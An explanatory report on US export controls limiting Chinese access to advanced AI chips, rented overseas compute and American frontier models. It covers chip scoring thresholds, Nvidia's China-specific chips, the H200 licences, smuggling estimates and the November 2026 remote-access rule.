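# Restricting China's access to AI chips and frontier AI models

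## What is being restricted, and why

The United States restricts which advanced chips Chinese developers of artificial intelligence (AI) can buy, which chips they can rent in other countries, and which American models they can use over the internet. The limits on chips are legal rules set by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that controls exports of civilian goods with military uses. Broad rules have covered purchases since October 2022 and large-scale renting since November 2026. The limits on models have mostly been company policy, though for eighteen days in June 2026 the Commerce Department treated access to two American models as an export that needed a licence. All of these measures concern frontier models, the AI models at or near the highest general capability available at a given time.

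### How developers make and sell a frontier model

A trained model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, that determine what the model produces in response to any input. Training sets these weights. The developer starts with random numbers, feeds in text, code or images, measures how far the model's prediction is from what came next, and adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. The developer repeats this over trillions of words. In a later stage, the developer gives the model tasks, such as programming problems, and adjusts the weights to make good answers more likely.

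Each calculation is simple, but there are so many that developers spread the work of training over thousands of specialised chips, wired together and running for weeks or months. The American company Nvidia designs most of these chips. Developers also need chips to run the model each time a customer uses it, and for the experiments that help researchers decide what to train next. People in the field call this computing power "compute". A developer that is short of it has to choose between a larger training run, more experiments and more customers.

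Anyone who holds the weights can copy them like any other file, run the model on their own machines and alter it. Some developers, including many Chinese ones, release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. The leading American companies mostly keep the weights of their best models on their own servers and sell access through an app, a cloud service or an API (application programming interface). With an API, the customer's program sends a request over the internet and gets back only the answer, which the developer's chips compute. The law firm Greenberg Traurig points out in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* that companies build API calls into internal tools and autonomous agents, so a person may be using a model without logging in to its developer's platform.

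### What a developer loses at each point

Chips that a developer owns are the most flexible of the three resources. The developer can use them to train models, deploy them or run experiments, and no supplier can cut them off. A Chinese developer that cannot buy the best chips has to use weaker American chips, Chinese-made chips, smuggled chips or rented ones. BIS's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022) announced rules that extended the bureau's jurisdiction to certain advanced computing products made abroad, which matters because factories in Taiwan make most of Nvidia's chips.

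Chinese companies can get around a ban on buying AI chips by renting them abroad. For example, a data-centre owner in Malaysia can lawfully acquire the chips and charge a Chinese company to run its own software on them remotely, so no chip enters China. Michael Lawler, a Republican congressman who introduced a bill to close the gap, told Congress that controls on physical exports did not apply to this arrangement, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). Rented chips are nearly as good as owned ones for training, because the renter uses its own code and data and keeps the resulting weights. A Chinese developer that can neither buy nor rent these chips has to rely on whatever chips it can find in China for its frontier work.

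Querying an American model is a different kind of access, because the customer gets answers but no weights. A developer that loses this access can still train its own models, but it can no longer build products on the American model, use it to write code for research, or train another model on its answers, a practice called distillation. Restrictions on this access have usually come from the companies themselves. When OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, announced in June 2024 that it would block API traffic from China, Chinese developers including Zhipu AI invited its customers to switch to their products, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Warns it Will Block Access to AI Tools From China* (2024). Many people in China had been reaching OpenAI's tools through virtual private networks, which disguise a user's location. The restriction was therefore incomplete, and it also sent some business to the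 competitors it was meant to hold back.

Governments could also restrict exports of model weights. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually known as the AI Diffusion Rule, included a control on exporting the weights of certain advanced closed models, but BIS never enforced it.

### How an export control works

Most American commercial exports need no licence, as BIS explains in *Commerce Control List Classification*. Whether a shipment needs one depends on what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it, and what the recipient will do with it (BIS 2020).

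An exporter of AI chips first checks the Commerce Control List, the catalogue of controlled goods, software and technology, which lists the most powerful AI chips under the number 3A090. A country chart then shows which destinations require a licence for chips with that number. The recipient can also trigger a licence requirement, either because it is on BIS's Entity List or, for advanced chips, because of where it or its parent company is headquartered. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) describes guidance from May 2026 under which exports of these chips to a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore need the same licence as exports to Shanghai. ("D:5" is the group of countries under an American arms embargo, which includes China, Russia and Iran.) The intended use can trigger a requirement too, as in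 the October 2022 rules, which covered items bound for a supercomputer in China.

A licence requirement, unlike a ban, lets exporters apply for permission to sell. BIS and other departments review each application under a stated policy. A "presumption of denial" means the applicant should expect a refusal, while "case-by-case review" leaves the outcome open. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved certain chips for China from the first policy to the second, so exporters still needed a licence but no longer had to expect a refusal. Officials can approve many exports even to companies on the Entity List. According to BIS's *Annual Report to Congress* for 2025, the Biden administration granted over 2,100 licences for exports to listed companies, most of them for the Chinese chipmaker SMIC and the electronics company Huawei, while BIS granted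 16 in the last three quarters of 2025, under the Trump administration. The Trump administration wrote that comparison to flatter itself, and it compares a whole presidency with nine months, but the gap is too large for the difference in time to explain.

The legal basis for the restrictions is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA), and the detailed rules are in the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). Together they let BIS act quickly. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) states that the Act allows the bureau to issue a final rule without first inviting comments. BIS can also skip the public rule and send an "is-informed letter", which tells one company that it needs a licence for stated exports. When a company in the United States shares controlled technology or source code with a foreign employee, the law treats this as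 a "deemed export" to the employee's country.

The law allows heavy penalties. BIS's *Penalties* lists a criminal maximum of 20 years in prison and $1 million per violation, and a civil maximum of $374,474 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. For large chip deals, the only civil limit large enough to matter is the one based on transaction value. BIS can also bar an offender from taking part in any export under its rules, which may be worse than a fine for a technology company. Violations are harder to detect than to punish. In fiscal year 2025, BIS made 1,840 checks across 73 countries on how foreign recipients were using goods of all kinds, and only 54 of these took place before shipment.

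A company's own restrictions rest instead on its terms of service, and the usual penalty is a closed account. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, acknowledged in *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) that Chinese companies had kept using its services through subsidiaries in other countries. It responded with an ownership test much like the one BIS applies to chips.

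### The main steps since 2022

- October 2022: BIS requires licences to send advanced AI chips, and equipment for making advanced chips, to China.
- July 2024: OpenAI begins to block API traffic from China and other countries it does not serve, from the 9th of the month according to Caixin's *OpenAI Enforces Harsher API Restrictions on Unsupported Countries* (2024).
- January 2025: BIS publishes the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for chips and some model weights, and announces four months later that it will not enforce it.
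- September 2025: Anthropic bars companies more than half owned by firms from China or other unsupported regions, wherever they operate.
- June 2026: the Commerce Department requires Anthropic to get a licence before any foreign person uses two Claude models, then lifts the requirement on the 30th, as Miller (2026) reported in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.
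- November 2026: BIS requires a licence for advanced chips going to data centres that rent large amounts of compute to Chinese companies, and formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule.

### Three aims

Supporters say these measures keep AI from China's armed forces and intelligence services, slow Chinese frontier development in general, and preserve an American lead. A measure could achieve any one of these aims and fail at the other two.

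In October 2022, the official justification was mainly military. BIS said that China used advanced chips and supercomputers to develop weapons of mass destruction, to improve the speed and accuracy of military decisions, and to commit human rights abuses. In the rule itself, BIS (2022) also cited "military-civil fusion", the Chinese government's strategy of sharing technology between civilian industry and the armed forces. The official case relies heavily on this idea. If the army can use whatever a civilian laboratory builds, then keeping the technology from the army requires keeping it from civilian laboratories too, and the aim widens from slowing the military to slowing all Chinese developers.

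Four years later, BIS stated the broader aim outright in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), writing that the new restrictions would undermine the ability of companies from countries of concern to train advanced models on American chips. (The rule uses "SI", for "super intelligence", because an executive order has replaced the term "AI" in official use.) BIS still gave weapons development, cyber-espionage and disinformation as its reasons. It also exempted the systems that online shops and social media companies use to recommend products and posts, saying they do not pose the same threat. This exemption is some evidence that BIS is not trying to hold back every kind of Chinese AI.

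The aim of keeping a lead appears more often in descriptions of the policy than in the legal texts. ABC News described the chip ban as an effort to keep an edge over China in AI. Covington's *US Imposes Additional Export Controls Restrictions on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing* (2022) presented the first rules as a new policy of "technology containment" that Jake Sullivan, then national security adviser, had previewed a few weeks earlier. Anthropic combined all the aims when it explained its ownership rule. It said Chinese-controlled customers might serve military and intelligence agencies, use distillation to advance their own models, and then compete with American companies. Anthropic is one of those companies, so it has a commercial interest in the restrictions it recommends.

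The June 2026 order on the Claude models does not fit this scheme well. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the department relied on a provision about military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia, but applied the requirement to every foreign person in the world.

The three claims need different evidence. Assessing military denial requires knowing what Chinese military and intelligence bodies use, from procurement records for example, and whether they could do the same work with Chinese chips or a free open-weight model. Running a finished model takes far fewer chips than training one, so an army with priority access to a country's chips might get what it needs even while commercial developers face shortages. The November 2026 rule applies only above a threshold of computing power, which makes it better suited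 to stopping large training runs than small military jobs, though separate rules cover exports for military-intelligence use.

Showing that the limits slow Chinese frontier development requires a comparison with what Chinese developers would have built without them. The fact that Chinese models trail American ones is not enough, because their developers might lack money, data or experienced researchers. The evidence would need to show that a shortage of compute is what holds them back, that the controls caused it, and that smuggling, renting and distillation have not made up for it.

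America's lead depends on the progress of both countries, so evidence about China alone cannot establish it. Suppose the controls delay a Chinese model by six months, but lost sales to China leave American companies with less to invest and delay their next model by two months. The lead then grows by four months. Forecasts of the lead often use compute as a stand-in for capability. *Recursive Self-Denial*, by Rhodium Group, a research firm that follows the Chinese economy, compares the compute installed in the United States with the total available to Chinese firms. It estimates that under strict enforcement the American advantage would reach 12 to 1 in 2027. By 2030, it would be 17 to 1 if China's own chip production grows slowly, but 5 to 1 if production grows fast. A looser policy that let Chinese firms rent compute from American cloud companies would also lead to a ratio of 5 to 1 in 2030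 if Chinese production grows slowly. On these figures, the success of China's chip factories matters about as much as the choice of US policy.

People also disagree about what a lead is for. Rhodium Group traces much of the disagreement to whether AI systems that build their own successors would give the front-runner a decisive advantage. Anthropic and many advocates of strict controls think the United States has a short window in which its compute could matter a great deal. Jensen Huang, who until November 2026 ran Nvidia, which makes money selling the chips, has argued that tighter controls push China towards self-reliance and waste a chance to keep it dependent on American technology. If he is right, tighter controls could give the United States a larger lead for a few years but a smaller one afterwards.

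## Controls on selling AI chips to China

BIS decides which chips need a licence by scoring their arithmetic speed and comparing the score with thresholds. Since 2022, Nvidia has repeatedly designed chips that fall just under the thresholds, and BIS has then changed the thresholds.

### How the rules score a chip

The main score is total processing performance (TPP). BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) defines it as 2 × MacTOPS × the bit length of the operation. MacTOPS is how many trillion times per second the chip can, at its theoretical peak, multiply two numbers and add a third. Running or training an AI model consists mostly of such steps. The industry counts each step as two operations, so 2 × MacTOPS is normally the speed on the manufacturer's data sheet. Bit length is the number of binary digits in the numbers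 being multiplied. Multiplying by bit length makes speeds at different precisions comparable, since a chip can typically do twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones.

Nvidia's H100, the standard chip for training frontier models in 2023 and 2024, performs about 989.5 trillion 16-bit operations per second. Its score is therefore:

TPP = 989.5 × 16 ≈ 15,832

The H100 is twice as fast at 8 bits as at 16, so its score is the same at both. If a chip's score differs between precisions, the highest one counts. The rule uses the speed for ordinary "dense" calculations, not the doubled speed Nvidia advertises for "sparse" ones, which skip some of the zeros.

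A company could easily get around a threshold on TPP alone by selling small chips that each fall below it and letting the customer wire many of them together. BIS therefore also uses performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip's processing silicon in square millimetres. The H100 has about 814 square millimetres of this silicon, so its performance density is about 19.4.

A data-centre chip needs a licence for China if it falls into either of two categories:

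- **3A090.a:** TPP of at least 4,800, or TPP of at least 1,600 with a density of at least 5.92.
- **3A090.b:** TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 with a density from 1.6 up to 5.92, or TPP of at least 1,600 with a density from 3.2 up to 5.92.

The H100 has more than three times the total processing performance (TPP) needed for the stricter category. Chips that aren't designed or marketed for data centers, such as gaming cards, are exempt if their TPP is below 4,800.

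BIS has changed the list of destinations more often than the thresholds. In February 2025, exporters needed a licence to send chips in the stricter category to any country. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the November 2026 rule restored the earlier requirements for three groups of countries, including China, and added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand because buyers there might pass chips on.

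### How Nvidia designed chips to fit

Under the October 2022 rule, a chip needed a licence only if it had both a speed score of at least 4,800 and a link to other chips that could carry at least 600 gigabytes per second. The link matters in training, where thousands of chips constantly exchange results. Nvidia kept the H100's speed, cut the link to 400 gigabytes per second, and sold the result in China as the H800. In October 2023, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (Federal Register, 2023) replaced these criteria with the two categories above, so a slower link no longer exempted a chip from the licence requirement.

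Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had a TPP of 2,368 and a density of about 2.9, slightly under the lowest limits that would have restricted its sale (2,400 and 3.2). It did arithmetic about a seventh as fast as the H100, but its memory was faster.

| Chip | TPP | Link to other chips (GB/s) | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 15,832 | 900 | 3,350 |
| H800, for China | 15,832 | 400 | 3,350 |
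| H20, for China | 2,368 | 900 | 4,000 |
| H200 | 15,832 | 900 | 4,800 |
| B200 | 36,000 | 1,800 | 8,000 |

TPP does not measure memory, which is a weakness. To produce each word of an answer, a chip has to read the model's weights from memory, so memory speed often limits how fast it can serve customers. The H20 was poor for training but good for running finished models.

In April 2025 BIS sent Nvidia an is-informed letter requiring a licence for the H20 and for any chip that matched its memory or link speed. In July Nvidia said the government had promised to grant licences, and in August it agreed to give the government 15% of its revenue from H20 sales in China.

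### The H200 licences

President Trump went much further on 8 December 2025, when he announced that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200, which has almost seven times the H20's TPP. BIS carried this out in January 2026 by switching to case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. AMD's MI325X, which BIS named alongside the H200, has a TPP of about 20,900, so BIS seems to have set the limits to fit existing products. Nvidia's B200 exceeds both limits.

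The applicant also has to meet several conditions:

- The chip was already on sale in the United States when the rule appeared.
- Shipments of the product to China stay at or below half of the number shipped to customers in the United States.
- The sales do not delay American orders or take factory capacity away from them.
- An independent American laboratory tests samples from each shipment before it leaves the United States.
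- The buyer screens its own customers, and the applicant lists any remote users from China, Russia, Iran and five other places.

The first condition excludes new chips designed to fit the limits, as Nvidia's H800 and H20 were.

The policy applies only to exports from the United States to users in China or Macau. BIS kept the presumption of denial for chips shipped directly from a factory in Taiwan and for chips going to Chinese companies' sites in other countries. An H200 made in Taiwan therefore has to pass through the United States before going to China, and the government collects a 25% tariff when the chip enters the United States. The tariff uses the same performance thresholds as the export policy, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The chips are probably routed this way because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports.

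Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, argued in *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) that controlled sales would strengthen the American technology ecosystem. Jensen Huang called conceding the Chinese market "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). Opponents of the sales include the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a hawkish Washington think tank, which argued in *Even Limited Sales of High-End Chips to Chinese Buyers* (2026) that even small sales pose a serious risk.

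The rule allows large sales. *Regulations and implications of selling NVIDIA's H200 chips* cites an estimate by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank, that capping sales at half the American volume would permit about 900,000 H200-equivalents.

### How many chips China received

US officials approved the export of 879,868 Nvidia and AMD chips to China, out of 3.4 million that companies had asked to send, according to licensing records the House Foreign Affairs Committee released on 19 November 2026 (Inquisitr, *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China*, 2026). The approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba. Both companies are on the Defense Department's list of alleged Chinese military companies, though some of the approved buyers were added only after the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had approved their licences.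 The total includes AMD chips, so the number of Nvidia H200s must be somewhat lower.

Far fewer chips arrived than were approved. The approvals ran from December 2025 to May 2026 and are labelled "Approved, not shipped", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). Kessler told Congress on 14 July that there had been "minimal exports" of H200s, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). By then the main obstacle was that Beijing was withholding permission for large imports. China let in the first deliveries in August, but each company had to keep most of its allowance outside the mainland, according to James's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (2026).

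Nvidia's accounts are the best evidence on deliveries after that. The company sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper chips, the family that includes the H200, to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). At an assumed price of $25,000 to $30,000 each, that would be 80,000 to 96,000 chips. This is reasonably consistent with Reuters' reporting that several large internet companies had each obtained about 10,000.

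It is hard to reconcile with another Reuters figure, that around 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong waiting for Beijing's approval. At the same prices, those chips would be worth $15 billion to $18 billion, several times what Nvidia recorded. Nvidia may not yet have counted most of them as sold, or the figure may be too high. American export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, so only the Chinese government is keeping any chips stored there off the mainland. A cautious estimate is that mainland companies received tens of thousands of licensed H200s, perhaps 100,000, with an uncertain but possibly much larger number in Hong Kong.

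On 17 November 2026 Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, said the company was no longer shipping licensed Hopper chips to China and had left them out of its forecast. She gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent.

However, Nvidia still appears to have legal permission to ship H200s to China, and as of early December 2026 it could probably resume shipments without any change in the rules. On 2 December, Rhodium Group still treated a rollback of the H200 licences as hypothetical. *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026), in the state-owned Global Times, reported that Kevin Hassett, a White House economic adviser, had said a few days earlier that Washington would tighten controls if it confirmed that some of the most advanced chips had reached China.

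### Chips that Chinese companies design themselves

BIS restricts Chinese companies from having their own chip designs made at the best factories abroad and from buying the equipment to build such factories at home. A ban on selling finished chips would achieve little if they could do either.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gets its authority over foreign factories from the foreign direct product rule. Under this rule, an item made abroad falls under American export law if it is the direct product of certain American technology or software, or if it comes from a plant whose major equipment is itself such a product. Nearly every advanced chip factory uses American tools, so the rule covers chips that never enter the United States. BIS added new versions of the rule in December 2024, according to Cleary Trade Watch's *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced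 Chips to China* (2025). The November 2026 rule kept the version for advanced computing chips in force worldwide.

BIS first limited exports of chipmaking tools to China in October 2022 and extended the limits in 2023 and 2024. They are meant to restrict Chinese factories' ability to make small, dense circuits. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese telecoms analyst, told the state-run Global Times that the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuit patterns onto silicon, remained a bottleneck for China. Chinese state media usually stress progress towards self-reliance, which makes the admission somewhat more credible.

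High-bandwidth memory is another bottleneck. It consists of stacked memory chips placed beside the processor, and nearly all leading AI chips depend on it. BIS controls its export when its bandwidth exceeds 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre of area. The control does not cover memory already packaged with a processor, as in the H200, because the processor's own classification applies. It mainly affects Chinese companies that want to buy the memory separately for their own chips.

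Controls are harder to enforce at foundries, the factories that make chips to other companies' designs, because a foundry receives a layout with billions of transistors and cannot easily tell what the finished chip will do. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule* describes how foundries struggled to detect customers who misdescribed their designs. Huawei's Ascend 910C, for example, is widely believed to contain silicon that the Taiwanese foundry TSMC made for it illicitly.

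Since January 2025 BIS has put the burden of proof on the manufacturer. A foundry or packaging company has to presume that any logic chip made with a 16-nanometre or finer process belongs in category 3A090.a. It could originally overcome the presumption in three ways:

- A designer that BIS has approved or authorised attests to the chip's TPP and density.
- The foundry packages the chip itself, outside China, and attests that it has fewer than 30 billion transistors.
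- A packaging company on BIS's approved list attests to the same thing.

The H100 has 80 billion transistors, so 30 billion is a fairly low limit, but a designer could still divide a processor into smaller chips that each stay under it. The November 2026 rule removed both transistor-count routes for designers that are based in, or have a parent company in, China, Russia, other listed countries or the five countries newly subject to licensing. The Korean news article *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (이, 2026) describes the target as Chinese-funded front companies in South-East Asia that kept their transistor counts low and had AI chips made in Korea or Taiwan. The rule also removes these routes for legitimate small designers in Singapore or Malaysia.

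TSMC reacted within days. It will halt some Chinese orders at 16 nanometres and below unless the customer gets an American licence, according to The Straits Times' *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026). Most Chinese designers will have to use 28- and 40-nanometre processes, which are more than a decade old, and do without high-bandwidth memory.

### Smuggling and enforcement

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI development, estimates that smugglers brought chips equivalent to about 660,000 H100s into China through 2025, roughly a third of the country's AI computing power. The figure appears in *The China syndrome threatens America’s AI lead even with chip controls* (2026), a ChinaTechNews commentary that argues for stricter laws. CNAS had earlier estimated that smugglers brought in between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips in 2024 alone, with a median estimate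 of 140,000.

The width of that range is more informative than the median, because nobody can count smuggled chips directly. Researchers have to infer the number from reported deals, resale listings and shipments to buyers who seem unable to use what they bought. The two estimates cover different periods and use different units, but both are high enough that smuggling could matter for frontier training, which takes tens of thousands of chips.

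An H200 has the same TPP as an H100, so if most of the 879,868 chips approved for sale to China were H200s, the US government approved more computing power in six months than Epoch AI thinks smugglers moved in all the years up to 2025. If all the chips had arrived, they would have added over 40% to the Chinese total implied by Epoch AI's figures.

Prosecutions have so far covered only a small part of the trade. In December 2025, on the same day that Trump said he would allow H200 sales, the Justice Department announced that Hao Global, a Texas company, and its owner had pleaded guilty in a scheme to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s. At $30,000 each, that is about 5,000 chips, or less than 1% of Epoch AI's estimate. A much larger criminal investigation concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that handled at least $7.5 billion in Nvidia shipments. Whether those chips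 reached China is still unresolved.

BIS has to prevent smuggling with few inspections before shipment, and its vetting of legal buyers has also failed at times. The New York Times found that the Commerce Department had cleared H200 sales to New Matrix, a Chinese firm with an empty registered address and ties to a sanctioned investment fund, according to ChinaTechNews. The November 2026 rule gives the bureau five more countries to license and police, and Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) questions whether it has the capacity. Capacity may not be the only constraint, since Rhodium Group describes reports that the department paused its Megaspeed inquiry after Nvidia's general counsel contacted BIS.

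### Bills in Congress

Several bills would take some of these decisions away from the administration. The AI OVERWATCH Act, which the Republican congressman Brian Mast introduced in December 2025, would treat chip exports somewhat like arms sales. Bloomberg Government's *Congress Revisits Export Curbs After Trump's H200 Approval* (2025) explains that the administration would have to notify Congress before licensing any chip at least as capable as the H20 for sale to adversaries. Congress would then have 30 days to pass a joint resolution blocking the licence. This check is limited because such a resolution normally needs the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto. Still, the notification requirement alone would have made the H200 approvals public months earlier.

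The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the bill 42–2 in January 2026. According to Forkast, by July the Senate Armed Services Committee had voted 18–9 for an annual defence bill that also included the Chip Security Act, on tracking smuggled chips, and the MATCH Act, on exports of chipmaking equipment. Mast also offered a chip-licensing amendment to a House bill in June. None of these measures appears to have become law by early December. In late November Michael McCaul, another senior Republican, still predicted bipartisan support for chip legislation in the next Congress.

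A server at a known location could track a chip by sending it a message and timing the reply. Signals cannot travel faster than light, so a quick reply proves that the chip is nearby. A slow reply is inconclusive, because network delays can also cause it. The method could show that a chip sold to Malaysia is still roughly where it should be, but not who is using it.

Nvidia opposes much of this. Huang, who resigned as chief executive in November 2026 and returned eleven days later, has argued that the AI OVERWATCH Act would make American companies less competitive. He told Congress at the start of December that Nvidia had broken no trade laws. On tracking, the company said in 2025 that its chips should not have back doors or remote "kill switches", because hackers could exploit them. But software can check a chip's location without being able to switch the chip off, and later that year Nvidia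 built optional location software for its customers. Smugglers would presumably not install it, so the remaining disagreement is largely about whether the law should require it.

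## Renting American chips in other countries

Until November 2026, a Chinese developer could lawfully train a model on chips it could not lawfully import, because BIS did not regard the use of a remote computer as an export. The chips stayed in a data centre in a country such as Malaysia, and only code, data and the finished weights crossed the Chinese border.

### Why renting was lawful

BIS concluded in a January 2009 advisory opinion that providing computing capacity through a grid or cloud was not subject to the EAR. It reaffirmed the opinion in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Both dates are well before anyone trained a large language model.

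Since November 2023, BIS has required a licence for chips going to Chinese-headquartered companies in other countries, according to Mondaq, a site that republishes law firms' briefings. So Alibaba could not buy H100s for its own site in Malaysia without a licence, but it could rent them from a Malaysian owner.

When BIS said in May 2025 that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, some exporters wondered whether the headquarters requirement had lapsed too. BIS said in guidance in May 2026 that it had not. NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* says it is unclear how many chips exporters shipped in the meantime, and that the guidance did not require data centres to stop using them. Chinese companies may therefore own some of the American chips they use abroad, rather than rent them.

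### How much Chinese developers rented

BIS did not put a number on the practice when it restricted it, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing Abroad* (2026). The best available clue is a forecast. Rhodium Group estimates that strict enforcement against remote access and smuggling, together with an end to H200 sales, would raise the American compute advantage in 2027 from 6 to 1 to 12 to 1. If the American total stays the same, Chinese firms would lose half their compute. (The loss is slightly smaller if American companies get the chips instead.)

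Renting can only be part of that half. Epoch AI estimates that smuggled chips made up a third of the computing power inside China through 2025, which suggests that smuggling is a large part of the rest. A very rough guess is that renting would have supplied between a tenth and a third of Chinese firms' compute in 2027, though the share could be much higher for frontier training.

Some companies clearly depended on renting chips abroad. The Business Times reports in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) that Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, expects much longer intervals between major releases if it loses its overseas compute, according to people familiar with the matter. They also said the new rule could delay the next flagship model from Z.AI (formerly Zhipu AI). The newspaper also cites a New York Times report that the company Speedmatrix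 ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a data centre owned by the conglomerate YTL in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore.

In *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls* (2026), the economist Alicia Garcia Herrero writes that Chinese firms are the dominant customers for rented AI compute in South-East Asia. That is better evidence of how much the region's compute providers depend on China than of how much China depends on them.

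Renting also gave Chinese developers better chips than they could buy. BIS's H200 policy excludes Nvidia's B200 and anything faster, while data centres in Asia were renting out the newer B300.

### What the November 2026 rule requires

The new rule (RIN 0694-AK50) took effect on 19 November 2026. The Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote it, according to BIS's press release *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). BIS issued the rule and has to enforce it.

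The central provision is a new section of the EAR, 744.24, which still regulates chips rather than computing services. A company needs a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced chips if it knows they will go into a data centre that provides a large amount of compute to Chinese companies. The section covers chips in category 3A090 and computers that contain them, but not high-bandwidth memory sold separately. Foreign-made products are usually exempt from American export law if their American content is small enough, but Morrison Foerster points out that this exemption does not apply here.

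Under the nationality test, the rule covers a customer if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo. BIS already applies this test to chip buyers. The data centre can be anywhere outside the United States. The rule also covers indirect access, so an operator cannot avoid it by selling capacity to a reseller that it knows will pass that capacity on to Alibaba.

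The seller must have "knowledge" of this use at the time of the transaction. Under the EAR, knowledge includes being aware that the use is highly probable, and BIS can infer that awareness from a company's deliberate avoidance of the facts. BIS also tells exporters and data centres to investigate who directly or indirectly owns or controls their customers.

The rule also covers an operator that imports chips for a Malaysian bank and later rents them to a Chinese AI developer, because the EAR define a transfer within a foreign country to include a change in an item's end use or end user. The operator needs a licence once Chinese customers' access passes the threshold, even if the chips never move.

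That threshold is 12,000,000 in aggregate TPP, the speed score that BIS uses to classify chips. The total is counted across a single data centre or a group of "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster describes as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole.

Data centres that already provided this much compute to Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. If they carry on without one, they "face future export restrictions". BIS is taking public comments until 19 January, so it could still amend the rule before the deadline.

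The exemption for commercial recommender systems allows a large and lucrative use of AI chips by Chinese internet companies. But it is difficult for operators to check that the chips are used only for this purpose, because the same chips can rank videos during the day and train a language model at night.

The separate licence requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil applies even if no Chinese customer is involved. Companies with an American headquarters or ultimate parent are exempt if the exporter reports the shipments, so Microsoft can equip a data centre in Johor much more easily than a Malaysian company can. Bureaucracy Times notes that the rule gives no country-by-country evidence for the diversion risk that BIS cites.

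### What fits under the threshold

An H100 scores 15,832, so the calculation is:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 chips

The limit is 757 H100s or H200s, which have the same score, or 333 B200s, which score 36,000. A cluster of 758 H100s, just over the limit, fills about 95 standard servers and draws roughly a megawatt, which is tiny for a modern data centre. Garcia Herrero says the threshold covers almost any AI data centre.

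How much training can such a cluster do? Large training runs typically achieve about 40% of a chip's peak speed. At 16-bit precision, 758 H100s would then perform:

758 × 989.5 trillion × 0.4 ≈ 3 × 10^17 operations per second

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, reported that training its V3 model in 2024 took about 2.8 million chip-hours on 2,048 H800s, which have the same TPP as H100s. The same run would take about five months on 758 of these chips, which is slow but feasible. V3 was a strong model for its time.

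California's 2025 law on frontier AI applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. A run of that size would take the cluster more than ten years, and a run a tenth as large would take about a year. 8-bit arithmetic could roughly halve these times. Even so, a developer confined to one such cluster could not train a large frontier model from scratch before competitors had built better ones.

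The cluster could do plenty of other useful work, such as training small models, testing research ideas, improving an open-weight model with further training, or serving customers. Z.AI built its GLM-5.4 on a model with 750 billion parameters (another word for weights), according to The Business Times. At one byte per parameter, a model of that size fits in the memory of 16 H100s with room to spare, so the cluster could run about 47 copies, each answering many users at once.

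The limit restricts how many chips customers can use at one time but not how long they can use them. Developers also keep finding ways to reach the same capability with less compute, so a fixed threshold of 12 million will allow stronger models every year.

### Weak points

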